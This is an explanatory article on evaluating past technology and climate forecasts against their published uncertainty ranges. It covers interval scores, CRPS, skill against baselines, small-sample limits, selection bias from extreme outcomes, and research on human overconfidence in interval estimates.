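# Judging past technology forecasts by their published uncertainty ranges

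## What a forecast with a range claims

A technology forecast predicts what a machine or method will cost, how well it will perform or when it will arrive. Careful forecasters publish a best estimate (or point estimate), which is a single value, and an uncertainty range around it. The range has a lower and an upper value, sometimes with a stated probability that the outcome will fall between them. People who check the forecast against events years later often look only at the best estimate.

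In an invented example, a forecaster in 2015 publishes a forecast of a component's price in 2025, with a median of 100 and an 80% range of 60 to 180. In 2025 the component sells for 170. One reader says the forecast was 70% off, while another says it was right because 170 is within the range.

"70% off" depends on the choice of denominator, since a miss of 70 is 70% of the forecast but only 41% of the outcome. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) lists both versions among the commonly used error measures, as "relative error" and "absolute percentage error" respectively. The bigger problem is that "70% off" leaves out everything the forecaster asserted beyond the figure of 100. Because 100 was her median, she gave a 50% chance to a price above it. If her range leaves equal chances beyond each end, which the label "80% range" doesn't guarantee, she also gave a 10% chance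 to a price above 180. A price of 170 or more then had a somewhat better than one-in-ten chance under her forecast, so the outcome was high but didn't contradict what she published.

Calling the forecast right because its range contained the outcome doesn't show that the range was useful. A range of 1 to 10,000 would also have contained 170, but nobody could have planned anything with it. We also can't learn much about the 80% from one hit, because a forecaster whose 80% ranges contain the outcome only half the time would still have had an even chance of this hit.

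The 80% is the range's nominal coverage, the stated probability that it will contain the outcome. Empirical coverage is the share of ranges that did contain the outcome, and estimating it takes many ranges. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Sharpness is how narrow the ranges are, regardless of the outcomes. A forecaster can increase coverage by widening the ranges, so a fair score has to penalize width as well as misses. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. One such rule for ranges is the interval score, which is the width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside the range. Lower scores are better. The 60-to-180 forecast contained the outcome, so its score is just its width, 120.

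### Mean, median and mode

"Best estimate" can mean at least three things. The mean is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The median is the value that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. The mode is the most likely value. For a symmetric bell curve, all three are equal, so it doesn't matter which one is meant.

The probability distribution for a technology's arrival date is usually skewed, because a technology that doesn't exist yet can't arrive before today but can arrive very late. Suppose that at the start of 2025 a forecaster expects the wait for a new machine to follow a lognormal distribution (the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve), with a median of $m = 10$ years and a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.8$ on the log scale. The distribution peaks at $m e^{-\sigma^2}$, about 5.3 years, and its mean is $m e^{\sigma^2/2}$,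 about 13.8 years. The same forecast therefore has a most likely year of 2030, a median at the start of 2035, a mean late in 2038, and an 80% range from 2028 to 2052.

In this example, the most likely year is 2030, but it has only about a 7% chance, and the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 is about 26%. If the forecaster publishes "2030" as her best estimate and the year passes without the machine, critics will call the forecast a failure, although she gave about a 74% chance that the machine would not have arrived by then. The mean year is no longer finite once she allows a 5% chance that the machine never arrives, whereas the median moves by about half a year.

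Whether a forecaster reports the mean or the median can change how well the forecast scores. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset price over 100,000 successive days and compared three forecasters. A statistician who knew the true process predicted the mean each day, a pessimist always predicted 0.05, and an optimist always predicted 5. The statistician had by far the lowest average squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97. This happened because the process is skewed, with a median only 0.455 times the mean, and expected absolute error is lowest when forecasters report the median. When a forecaster with the statistician's knowledge reported the median instead, the average absolute error fell to 0.86.

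Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for a single number must either announce the scoring function beforehand or name the feature they want, such as the mean or the median, and then score it with a matching measure. Past forecasters mostly had no such instruction. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, looked at a survey in which economists give both a single number and a set of probabilities for US growth and inflation. Most of the single numbers were close to the centre of the same person's distribution, and those that weren't tended to be more optimistic. This is fairly reassuring for growth and inflation, where distributions are not wildly lopsided, but it is weaker evidence about arrival dates. *Probability distributions or point predictions?* (2014), also on survey forecasts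 of US growth and inflation, argues that surveys still have reason to ask for a single number directly, even when they collect a full distribution.

### Four things that look like the same shaded band

Forecast charts tend to show a line with shading around it. The shading can represent quite different things, and often nothing on the chart indicates which.

A forecast's range may be a probability interval. The outcome should fall outside an 80% interval one time in five, and if a long run of such intervals never misses, they are too wide. The IPCC (the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research) publishes intervals of this kind for equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Its best estimate is 3 °C, with a "likely" range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a "very likely" range of 2 to 5 °C. Both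 ranges are skewed, extending further above the best estimate than below it.

The shaded area may instead show the range of results from several models, or from many runs of one model. According to the glossary of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, runs of one model from different starting conditions show the climate's internal variability, and runs of several models add the effect of differences between models. The band does not account for errors that all the models share. Ten models with the same mistake can produce a narrow band in the wrong place, so a narrow band is not evidence that the forecast is right.

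A spread of experts' best guesses shows only how far the experts disagree about the middle of the range. Suppose ten engineers each name a year for the new machine, with answers between 2033 and 2038, but each would, if asked, give an 80% range of something like 2028 to 2052. A shaded band from 2033 to 2038 is then far narrower than the uncertainty any one of them would admit to. Expert elicitation, a structured procedure for drawing estimates from specialists, avoids this problem by asking each expert for a range as well. Even then, the order of work matters. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, warn that groups converge on a view and grow overconfident in it, and suggest that members write down their own assessments before any discussion.

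Finally, the edges may be a low and a high scenario. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) describe a well-known example in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*. In 1988, the climate scientist James Hansen and his co-authors ran their model on three emissions paths. They presented Scenario A as a path that must eventually lie on the high side of reality, Scenario C as a more drastic cut in emissions than most people had imagined, and Scenario B as "perhaps the most plausible of the three". The area between A and C looks like an interval when it is shaded on a chart, but it has no percentage attached.

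Scenario builders may not be trying to give a range with a stated probability. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sets out five futures for artificial intelligence and explicitly excludes estimates of their likelihood. For the original set, built in 2023, the office combined five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, into 32 combinations. Analysts removed the implausible and incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. Choosing for diversity is sensible for stress-testing policy, but it gives no reason to think that the five scenarios cover 80% of the probability, or any other share.

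Only a probability interval implies how often the outcome should fall outside it. Counting hits and misses for the other kinds of range can still reveal, for instance, that a family of models tends to predict values that are too high, but it cannot show that anyone was overconfident in a stated probability.

### Forecast, projection, scenario

A forecast states what the forecaster expects to happen, ideally with probabilities. The IPCC glossary uses "climate prediction" and "climate forecast" for the same thing, an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve from a particular starting state. If the forecaster ruled out an outcome and it happens, the forecast is refuted. If she gave it a low probability, its occurrence is some evidence against her forecast, and a long series of outcomes can show that her probabilities were off.

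A projection is a statement of what would happen if given conditions held. The IPCC defines it as resting on assumptions, about economic and technological development for example, "that may or may not be realized". Suppose a climate model projects 1 °C of warming on the assumption that emissions double, but emissions stay flat and the world warms by less. Because the assumption was wrong, the smaller warming does not refute the model. To test the model, a judge replaces the assumed emissions with the actual ones and works out what the projection would have been. This is called conditional evaluation. Hausfather and colleagues do something close to this by comparing the warming per unit of forcing, the push that greenhouse gases and other factors give to the planet's energy balance. They argue that climate modellers cannot be expected to foresee emissions, which depend on human behaviour,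 technology and economic growth.

This defence is legitimate but easy to abuse. If a forecaster states her conditions only after the forecast has missed, what she published was still a forecast, even if she now calls it a projection. It matters a good deal whether the original publication stated the conditions and whether she presented them as realistic at the time. Hausfather and colleagues include intent in their test, treating a model run as a projection of a possible future when its makers meant to use a realistic path of forcing.

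A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, usually without a probability. The glossary of the IPCC's synthesis report says that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". If a scenario does not come true, that therefore refutes very little. Events can still show that its internal logic was wrong, if its premises come about but the consequences it describes do not. They can also count against a whole set of scenarios, if the future resembles none of them.

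A report presented as a set of scenarios can still contain forecasts. *AI Scenarios 2030* disclaims prediction, but its key findings include statements that AI capabilities will continue to increase and that the market for the most advanced systems is expected to remain highly concentrated toward 2030. A later judge can fairly hold the Government Office for Science to those two forecasts without judging the five stories as predictions. Hansen's remark that Scenario B is perhaps the most plausible is a weaker example, since it gives no probability, but it is a reason to look at B before A or C.

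### When the probability comes as a word

Many published ranges express probability in words instead of a percentage. The IPCC has assigned numbers to its words. In the scale that Mastrandrea and colleagues set out in 2010, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%, while "unlikely" means at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. The Sixth Assessment Report still cites this guidance for IPCC practice.

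These words set minimum probabilities, which makes them looser than an 80% label. "Likely" covers everything from 66% to 100%, so a long run of "likely" ranges that caught the outcome 95% of the time would fit the label, whereas 80% ranges with the same record would be too wide. The guidance also calls the boundaries "fuzzy", so a record of 64% should not count for much against "likely" ranges. It describes a full distribution or a numerical probability as preferable when authors have enough information to give one.

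The IPCC rates "confidence" on a separate scale, from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality of the evidence and the agreement about it. Mastrandrea and colleagues say readers should not interpret it as a probability. They also let authors who cannot assign a likelihood publish a range with only a confidence level, and such a range has no stated miss rate.

### What a later judge has to ask

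The forecast and the outcome may measure different quantities. In the invented case, 170 might be a retail price and 100 a factory price, or only one might include ten years of inflation. The mismatch can be subtle. Hausfather and colleagues note that the old climate models report air temperature everywhere, while the observational records use water temperature over the oceans, and that this difference alone makes modelled warming trends about 7% higher than they would be in a like-for-like comparison.

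The date also matters, as does the time since publication. Hausfather and colleagues left the IPCC's 2007 projections out of their main analysis because ten years of data were too few to tell a good projection from a bad one.

The result can also depend on which range is used. If climate sensitivity turned out to be 4.5 °C, it would fall outside the IPCC's "likely" range but inside its "very likely" range, so a critic could accurately cite the first result and a defender the second. A judge should report both, along with the conditions the forecaster attached and whether they held.

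Finally, a forecast should be compared with a baseline, a simple rule such as no change or a continued trend, which it must beat to show skill. Hausfather and colleagues measure past climate models against a projection of zero change. For the component at 170, the comparison depends on its price in 2015. If it cost 90 then, a forecast of no change would have missed by 80, and the published median did slightly better, missing by 70. If it cost 165, a forecast of no change would have missed by only 5, and the published median did worse, even though the outcome fell inside the forecaster's range.

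## How to score a range

A forecaster can reach 100% coverage by publishing every range as zero to infinity. Requiring coverage to match the stated probability doesn't solve this, because useless ranges can meet that requirement too. If she has to publish 80% ranges, she can make four out of every five zero to infinity and the fifth implausible, such as a price between 3.00 and 3.01. In the long run, about 80% of her ranges will contain the outcome.

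*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proposes that forecasters aim for the greatest sharpness subject to calibration, so the best of several calibrated forecasters is the one with the narrowest ranges.

Their simulation shows why calibration needs this supplement. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer draws a number from a standard bell curve, then draws the outcome from a second bell curve centred on that number. The "ideal" forecaster knows the number and publishes the second curve. The "climatological" forecaster ignores the number and publishes the long-run distribution of outcomes every time. The "unfocused" forecaster knows the number but blends the correct curve with a copy shifted up or down by one unit. "Hamill's forecaster" picks at random among three faulty curves, one too high, one too low and one too wide.

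| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% range | Average width of the 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 |

A judge who counted only hits would have no reason to prefer the ideal forecaster to the climatological one, whose ranges are 41% wider because he ignores all available information about the current round.

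When forecasters publish full distributions, a judge can also check where in the distribution each outcome fell. If the probabilities are right, about a tenth of the outcomes should fall in each tenth of the distribution. Too many outcomes in the middle suggests that the ranges are too wide, and too many at both ends suggests that they are too narrow. If the number of outcomes rises or falls steadily from one end to the other, the forecasts are probably biased. All four simulated forecasters pass this check as well, so a judge still needs to compare the widths. A judge who has only ranges can do a crude version of the check by counting the outcomes above and below the ranges separately. If a fifth of outcomes miss their 80% ranges and all of those fall above, the coverage is correct but the ranges are too low.

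### The interval score

For a range from $l$ to $u$ with nominal coverage $1-\alpha$, the interval score is

$$S = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,d,$$

where $d$ is the distance by which the outcome falls outside the range, or zero if it falls inside. Some papers call it the Winkler score, and some flip the sign so that higher is better. An 80% range has $\alpha = 0.2$, so each unit of distance outside costs 10 points. For a 95% range each unit costs 40.

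Suppose three forecasters each publish an 80% range for the price of the component from the earlier example. The table gives their scores if the price turns out to be 170 and if it turns out to be 105.

| 80% range | Score at 170 | Score at 105 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 120 | 40 + 10 × 50 = 540 | 40 |
| 60 to 180 | 120 | 120 |
| 0 to 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |

The multiplier $2/\alpha$, which is 10 for an 80% range, makes the score proper. Suppose a forecaster considers raising her upper limit by one small unit. The extra width adds 1 point to her score for certain, and the change removes 10 points if the outcome lies above the limit. Since lower scores are better, she should keep raising the limit while she thinks the chance of a higher outcome is more than 10%, and stop where it is exactly 10%. The same reasoning holds at the lower end, so her best range runs from her 10th percentile to her 90th,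 which is the equal-tailed 80% range that matches her beliefs.

The 80-to-120 range scores far worse than the 60-to-180 range in one column of the table and three times better in the other, although the forecasts are the same in both. Because ranking two forecasters on one outcome largely ranks their luck, a judge needs their average scores over many outcomes to tell them apart. If the price were always either 105 or 170, the narrow range would have the better average as long as 170 occurred less than 16% of the time.

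The 0-to-1000 range loses both times, but it would beat 80 to 120 at any price above 216, and 60 to 180 at any price above 268. A forecaster who believes that such prices have a good chance should publish a range that wide, and she will score better for it if she is right. If prices keep landing between 60 and 180, her score will be 880 points worse each time than if she had published 60 to 180.

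This score has two problems when applied to old forecasts. First, it assumes that a range leaves equal probability above and below it. A forecaster may instead have published the shortest range with 80% probability, which is a different range when the quantity is skewed, and would lose points for that choice. Second, the score is in the unit of the outcome, so in an average over a component that costs 100 and a power plant that costs a billion, only the plant would matter. A judge can fix this second problem by first taking logarithms of the outcomes and the limits of the ranges. The score stays proper because this doesn't change which percentile each limit represents, but a lower limit of zero makes a range infinitely wide on a log scale.

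### Scores for a percentile or a whole distribution

Quantile loss scores one percentile at a time. If a forecaster names a value as her 90th percentile, the loss is 0.9 for each unit by which the outcome exceeds that value, or 0.1 for each unit by which it falls short. She minimizes her expected loss by naming the value that she thinks the outcome has a 10% chance of exceeding. For the quantile at level $\tau$, the two rates are $\tau$ and $1-\tau$. Both rates are 0.5 for a median, so the loss is half the absolute error.

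The interval score for an 80% range is ten times the sum of the quantile losses at its two ends. If the range is 60 to 180 and the outcome is 170, the loss is 0.1 × 110 = 11 at the lower end and 0.1 × 10 = 1 at the upper end, so the interval score is 10 × 12 = 120. Quantile loss is more convenient when a forecast has only one limit ("a 90% chance that it will cost less than 180") or when a judge wants to score the median together with the range.

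The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, needs a full distribution. For every threshold $z$, the forecast implies a probability $F(z)$ that the outcome will be at most $z$. The outcome $y$ then settles each of these claims as true or false. The squared gap between the probability and the truth (1 or 0) is the Brier score for that threshold, and the CRPS adds up the gaps over all thresholds:

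$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz.$$

A forecaster gets a better score by putting probability near the outcome, even if she doesn't put it exactly there. The score is in the same unit as the outcome, and for a point forecast it equals the absolute error, so a judge can compare someone who gave one number with someone who gave a distribution.

The logarithmic score is $-\log f(y)$, where $f$ is the forecast's probability density and $y$ is the outcome. It depends only on the density at the outcome, so a forecast gets no credit for placing probability close to it. A forecaster who gave the outcome zero density gets an infinite penalty. Gneiting and colleagues note that the score lacks robustness and prefer the CRPS for that reason.

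The difference between the CRPS and the logarithmic score is easiest to see when a forecast misses badly. For example, two forecasts could be bell curves centred on 100, with standard deviations of 10 and 40. If the outcome is 170, the CRPS is 64 for the narrow curve and 49 for the wide one, against 70 for a bare forecast of 100. The logarithmic scores are 27.7 and 6.1, because the wide curve's density at the outcome is more than two billion times the narrow curve's. Anyone who thinks a forecaster should be penalised heavily for calling something practically impossible when it then happens will like the logarithmic score. But one such outcome can decide a whole comparison, and it may be a data error.

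Most published technology forecasts give a central value and two limits, but no probability density. To compute the logarithmic score, a judge has to fit a distribution to those three numbers, and her choice of tail can then determine the result. The interval score and quantile loss are safer for these forecasts because they use only what the forecaster published.

### Scoring the best estimate

Gneiting showed that squared error suits a best estimate that is a mean, and absolute error suits one that is a median. Percentage errors are more likely to mislead, but they are popular for costs and sales, which are never negative. In three business surveys he collected, published between 1995 and 2007, 44% to 52% of respondents used the absolute percentage error and at most 10% used squared error.

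The absolute percentage error divides the miss by the outcome. A forecast that is too low can therefore be at most 100% off, while one that is too high can be off by any amount, so forecasters gain by going low. The relative error divides the miss by the forecast, so they gain by going high. In Gneiting's simulation, the pessimist's average absolute percentage error was about one-eighteenth of the statistician's, and the optimist's average relative error was 0.87, compared with 0.97 for the statistician.

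Gneiting also derives the best number to report under each measure. By his formulas, a forecaster with the beliefs about waiting time in the earlier example should report her mean, 13.8 years, if the judge uses squared error, and her median, 10 years, if the judge uses absolute error. She should report 5.3 years for absolute percentage error and 19 years for relative error. All four are honest "best estimates" based on the same beliefs, and the largest is more than three times the smallest.

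A judge can't fairly score an old "best estimate" on its own without knowing whether it was a mean, a median or some other summary. If the published range is lopsided, the judge can at least score the estimates with both squared and absolute error and report whether the ranking of forecasters changes.

### Skill against a baseline

An interval score of 120 or a CRPS of 49 means little in isolation, since some quantities are harder to predict than others. The usual remedy is a skill score,

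$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{average score of the forecast}}{\text{average score of the baseline}},$$

which is 1 for a perfect forecast, zero for one no better than the baseline and negative for one that is worse. Hausfather and colleagues' skill scores for climate models follow the same pattern.

A baseline forecast can also have a range. Gneiting and colleagues compared three ways to forecast wind speed two hours ahead at the Stateline wind energy centre, on the border of Oregon and Washington, using 5,136 forecasts from May to November 2003. The baseline was persistence, which predicts that the wind will stay as it is now. They turned this into a distribution by adding each of its 19 most recent errors to the current wind speed. The other two methods were a standard time-series model and one that uses readings from two other weather towers to identify the prevailing wind pattern.

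| Method | Outcomes inside the 90% range | Average width (m/s) | CRPS (m/s) | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 89.2% | 7.51 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Time-series model | 90.4% | 6.55 | 1.12 | 7% |
| Wind-pattern method | 88.4% | 5.31 | 0.97 | 19% |

The wind-pattern method ranks last on coverage alone, because its 88.4% is furthest from 90%. But its ranges are 29% narrower than the baseline's, and it has the best CRPS. The baseline has nearly perfect coverage even though it requires no understanding of the weather. Good coverage is therefore weak evidence of expertise in any field until someone has checked what coverage a naive rule would achieve.

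The baseline for a skill score may use only information that was available when the forecaster published, so a trend that a critic picks after seeing the outcome doesn't qualify. If the baseline happens to do very well, the ratio of the errors becomes very large. In the earlier case, where a forecast of no change missed by 5 and the published median by 70, the skill is −13, mostly because the baseline's error was so small. *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) points out that one can also construct realistic cases in which skilful forecasts rank below an ignorant no-change forecast simply because the judge chose a score that doesn't fit the summary the forecaster reported.

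### How much a few outcomes can show

Technology forecasters rarely publish thousands of ranges. A report might contain seven 80% ranges, and a reader might find ten years later that four of them contained the outcome. That is a hit rate of 57%, which looks bad next to the 80% the forecaster claimed.

If the seven outcomes are independent and each range has an 80% chance of containing its outcome, the number of hits follows a binomial distribution. A well-calibrated forecaster would then get four or fewer hits about 15% of the time, and three or fewer about 3% of the time. Four hits are therefore quite ordinary, while three would be reason for suspicion. All seven ranges would hit about 21% of the time, so a perfect record doesn't show that the ranges were too wide.

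Seven ranges are also too few to reliably expose an overconfident forecaster. If a forecaster's "80%" ranges contain the outcome 60% of the time, they will still score at least five hits out of seven in 42% of cases, and most readers would call five out of seven a decent record. Even with 100 independent ranges, the standard deviation of the hit rate is 4 percentage points, so a result anywhere from about 72% to 88% is compatible with a true rate of 80%.

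Comparing two forecasters on the same outcomes can be more productive than testing one against her label. In the wind study, the wind-pattern method had a lower CRPS than the time-series model in each of seven months. If the two methods were equally good, the wind-pattern method would have the lower score in all seven months once in 128 times. Gneiting and colleagues could treat the months as effectively independent because a two-hour forecast in May has little to do with one in June.

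The ranges in a ten-year technology forecast are seldom independent. Suppose seven ranges are for components that all contain the same metal, and its price doubles. All seven components may then exceed their ranges, and the judge would be counting one surprise seven times. In the extreme case where a single cause decides every outcome, a well-calibrated forecaster who gives 80% ranges will miss all seven 20% of the time. More generally, if the hits have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, $n$ ranges give about as much information about the hit rate as $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. Seven ranges with a correlation of 0.5 give about as much information as 1.75 independent ranges.

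Errors can also cluster in time. In *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, Cho and Matteson (2026) ran three general-purpose forecasting models on daily bicycle rentals from the Capital Bikeshare scheme. The models' 80% ranges often came close to 80% coverage on average across the paper's real-world series, but coverage sometimes fell below 60% over runs of 100 consecutive bicycle forecasts. The errors were largest in summer, when demand peaks and the ranges didn't widen enough. A technology forecaster's entire record may come from a single good or bad stretch, which can make the forecaster's ranges look better or worse than they would over a longer period.

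A large sample doesn't remove the problem if its members are correlated. In *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting*, Ciganda, Morini and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen-year forecasts of births per woman for 144 countries and territories, starting from 1995, 2000 and 2006. This gave them 432 forecast paths, but the three periods overlap, and a model that misses a regional decline misses it in several countries at once. Their significance tests treat countries as independent, which they warn may overstate the tests' precision. They put more weight on the size of a difference and on whether it has the same sign from all three starting years, which seems sensible for technology forecasts too.

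### Choosing which forecasts to judge

People tend to look up old forecasts after something dramatic has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasts only when the outcome was extreme makes good forecasters look bad, even when nobody cheats with the scores. The paper cites two examples of this practice. Economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis became famous, and in 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter in a trial over the lack of a warning before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later.

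In the simulation, part of each outcome is predictable and the rest is noise, which accounts for two thirds of the variance. A "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part and publishes the correct distribution. An "extremist" has the same information but adds 2.5 to every forecast, which is far too much, since the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. Over 10,000 cases, the average absolute error is 2.51 for the extremist and 0.64 for the perfect forecaster. But among the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist has the lower average error, 1.16 compared with 1.35.

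The extremist also beats the perfect forecaster on proper scores for the same extreme cases, with a CRPS of 0.79 against 0.96 and a logarithmic score of 1.88 against 2.30 (lower is better for both). Coverage has the same problem. The perfect forecaster's 80% ranges contain the outcome 80% of the time overall. But among the highest 5% of outcomes, a calculation from the simulation's formulas gives coverage of only about 27% for the perfect forecaster, compared with about 43% for the extremist.

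This happens because an extreme outcome usually combines a large predictable part with a lot of luck, and no forecaster can predict the luck. In this set-up, when the outcome is 2.1, the perfect forecast was on average only 0.7. Sorting cases by outcome therefore guarantees that honest forecasts will look too timid for the highest outcomes. The effect fades when outcomes are highly predictable, but a technology's price or arrival date ten years ahead is not.

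*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a perverse incentive. A forecaster who knows that people will check her record only after a catastrophe can always predict one, because nobody will check when it doesn't happen.

For those who care most about extremes, Lerch and colleagues suggest a weighted score that still includes every case. One version of the CRPS adds up the gaps only over thresholds in the region of interest, such as very high values. A false alarm then worsens the score even when the outcome is ordinary. The perfect forecaster again scores better than the extremist, at 0.018 to 0.575. This method requires full distributions, though, and Lerch and colleagues see no obvious equivalent for single-number forecasts.

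For technology forecasts, the main precaution is to choose the sample before looking at the results, for instance by taking every forecast that one agency published between two dates. Forecasts about technologies that became famous for getting cheap will include many ranges that were too high, even if the forecasters were well calibrated across all the technologies they covered.

A scorer can still legitimately group forecasts by something the forecaster knew when making them. Lerch and colleagues show that grouping by the forecast value is sound, because a calibrated forecaster's probabilities should match the observed frequencies whenever she gives the same forecast. Grouping by a starting price or a country's current fertility is also sound if the forecaster knew it at the time.

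Ciganda and colleagues sort their forecasts in this way, by births per woman in the starting year. They compare their own neural network with BayesTFR, the statistical model behind the United Nations' fertility projections. Over all countries and years, BayesTFR's ranges contain close to the stated share of outcomes. But for countries that started between 1.5 and 2.1 births per woman, its 80% ranges contain only about 63% of outcomes in the last five of the fifteen years. Across all fifteen years, 19.6% of this group's outcomes fall below the range, almost twice the 10% that the model implies.

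The paper attributes this to the eventual recovery of fertility built into BayesTFR. In these tests, the model predicted stable or rising fertility for countries starting below about 1.66 births per woman. The dividing line in the data was about 1.5, so fertility tended to fall in countries between the two values, contrary to the model's predictions. BayesTFR's ranges for the group were narrower than the neural network's but had a worse average interval score, although the paired comparison within this group alone is inconclusive.

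The neural network's average also hides variation between countries. Its 95% ranges contain every outcome in 57% of the countries and fewer than 80% of outcomes in another 6%. Some of this variation is to be expected when a country's fifteen yearly outcomes rise and fall together. The BayesTFR result is harder to attribute to chance because it has a consistent direction and a known cause. However, it is based on 69 countries that share many influences, and the rival model's developers carried out the comparison.

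## Experiments on how people make and judge ranges

People who estimate a range by judgment, without a statistical model, usually make it too narrow. In an experiment first reported in 1969, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges that they were 98% sure would contain the right answers. The students' ranges missed 42% of the answers, when well-calibrated ranges would have missed 2% (Yaniv and Foster, 1997, *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*).

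Yaniv and Foster ran three studies using 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the height of Mount Everest, with 43 or 44 respondents in each study. In the first, University of Chicago students answered as if a friend had asked them in casual conversation. They chose how precise to be, based on what they felt comfortable with, and could mark a century, a decade or a single year, for example. Respondents in the second study gave 95% ranges, and those in the third gave a best guess with a plus-or-minus error. The ranges contained the correct answer 55% of the time in the first study, 43% in the second and 45% in the third. The first figure falls to 46% without the coarsest option, which covered the whole scale and so always contained the answer.

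Asking respondents in the second study for 95% certainty seems to have made almost no difference to the ranges they gave, which were not significantly wider than those in the other two studies.

Even the best-calibrated person in the second study would have needed ranges five times as wide to reach 95% coverage, and the median person would have needed ranges 17 times as wide. If someone guesses that the US population is 200 to 260 million, a range five times as wide runs from 80 to 380 million, and one 17 times as wide starts below zero. The factors are so large because a few answers were wildly wrong. In the conversational study, tripling every range would have been enough for 80% coverage, but 95% coverage would have required an average factor of nine. A judge correcting a past forecaster's ranges for overconfidence therefore can't apply the same multiplier to 80% and 95% ranges.

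### How the wording changes the range

*Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) separates two reasons for low hit rates: people set the width of their ranges inconsistently, and they make them systematically too narrow. Inconsistency lowers the hit rate even when the average width is correct. Suppose a forecaster's errors follow a bell curve, and her 80% ranges alternate between half and one and a half times the correct width. They contain the outcome only 71% of the time, because halving a range's width lowers its hit rate more than widening it by half raises it. Soll and Klayman find that inconsistency explains part of the overconfidence, but that the main cause is systematic narrowness, with ranges sometimes only 40% of the necessary width. With bell-curve errors, an 80% range of that width would contain the outcome 39% of the time.

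Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author cite a study in which people who gave an 80% range in one step captured the true value 39% of the time. When the researchers asked for the two ends separately (a number with a 90% chance of being below the truth, then one with a 90% chance of being above it), the ranges captured it 57% of the time. The two questions are logically equivalent, so the 18-point gap is a good reason to find out how a forecaster produced her range before drawing conclusions about her character.

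Other formats also help. In a doctoral dissertation, Haran divided all possible values into bins and had people assign each a probability, totaling 100%. Ranges derived from these answers had significantly higher hit rates than 90% ranges from the same people. The bins might give hints about plausible values, but the method also did better in a second experiment that varied the number of bins and the span they covered. *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a study in which experts gave a realistic low value, a realistic high value and a best guess, and only then rated their confidence that the range would contain the truth. The hit rate for 80% ranges was 68.1%, which is still too low but far better than 39%.

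A more recent suggestion is to have people write down their instinctive range and then widen it. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) tries this on the career passing yards of the American football player Tom Brady. Stretching the initial range of 20,000 to 100,000 by a factor of 1.5 on a log scale gives a 50% range of 13,000 to 150,000. This rule of thumb is not based on an experiment, but it shows how little confidence a statistically minded person might place in a range that at first felt almost certain.

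### Whether professionals do better

Trivia questions are an imperfect stand-in for technology forecasts, partly because experimenters may pick questions with surprising answers. But professionals have similar hit rates on questions about their own field. Yaniv and Foster cite a study of business managers whose 90% ranges for quantities in their own industries contained the truth 38% to 58% of the time.

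McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in a paper also called *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, compared information technology professionals with students at the University of California, San Diego. Both groups answered questions about the IT industry and about the university, so each was the expert group on one topic. Experts and novices were about equally overconfident. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth, which raised their hit rate, but were also narrower, which lowered it by about as much. Someone looking only at hit rates would therefore miss the experts' greater knowledge. If an expert's errors and widths are both half of a novice's, the two have the same hit rate, but the expert's interval score is half as large, and lower scores are better.

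Actual forecasts show similar overconfidence. Moore, in *When Less Confidence Leads to Better Results*, describes a survey that asked chief financial officers of American companies to predict stock market returns. Their 80% ranges contained only 36% of the outcomes, according to Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running US survey of economists, respondents were on average 53% confident but right 23% of the time, according to Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024). However, one recession can cause many of these misses at once, so the samples contain less information than the same number of independent forecasts would.

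The New York Fed found that the uncertainty these economists state is in line with their actual errors in the short run, but not for horizons longer than one year. The data cover 1982 to 2022, according to Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024). Technology forecasts often look ten years ahead, so the long-horizon result is more relevant to them, though applying it still requires some extrapolation.

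*Overconfidence over the lifespan* notes that extensive practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback can reduce overconfidence, but people rarely get it. A technology forecaster who waits ten years to learn whether her range held gets perhaps three or four rounds of practice in a career. Her ranges are therefore unlikely to be much better calibrated than a manager's or an economist's. If her 80% ranges contained half the outcomes, she would be a fairly ordinary forecaster.

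### Why a narrow miss can beat a wide hit

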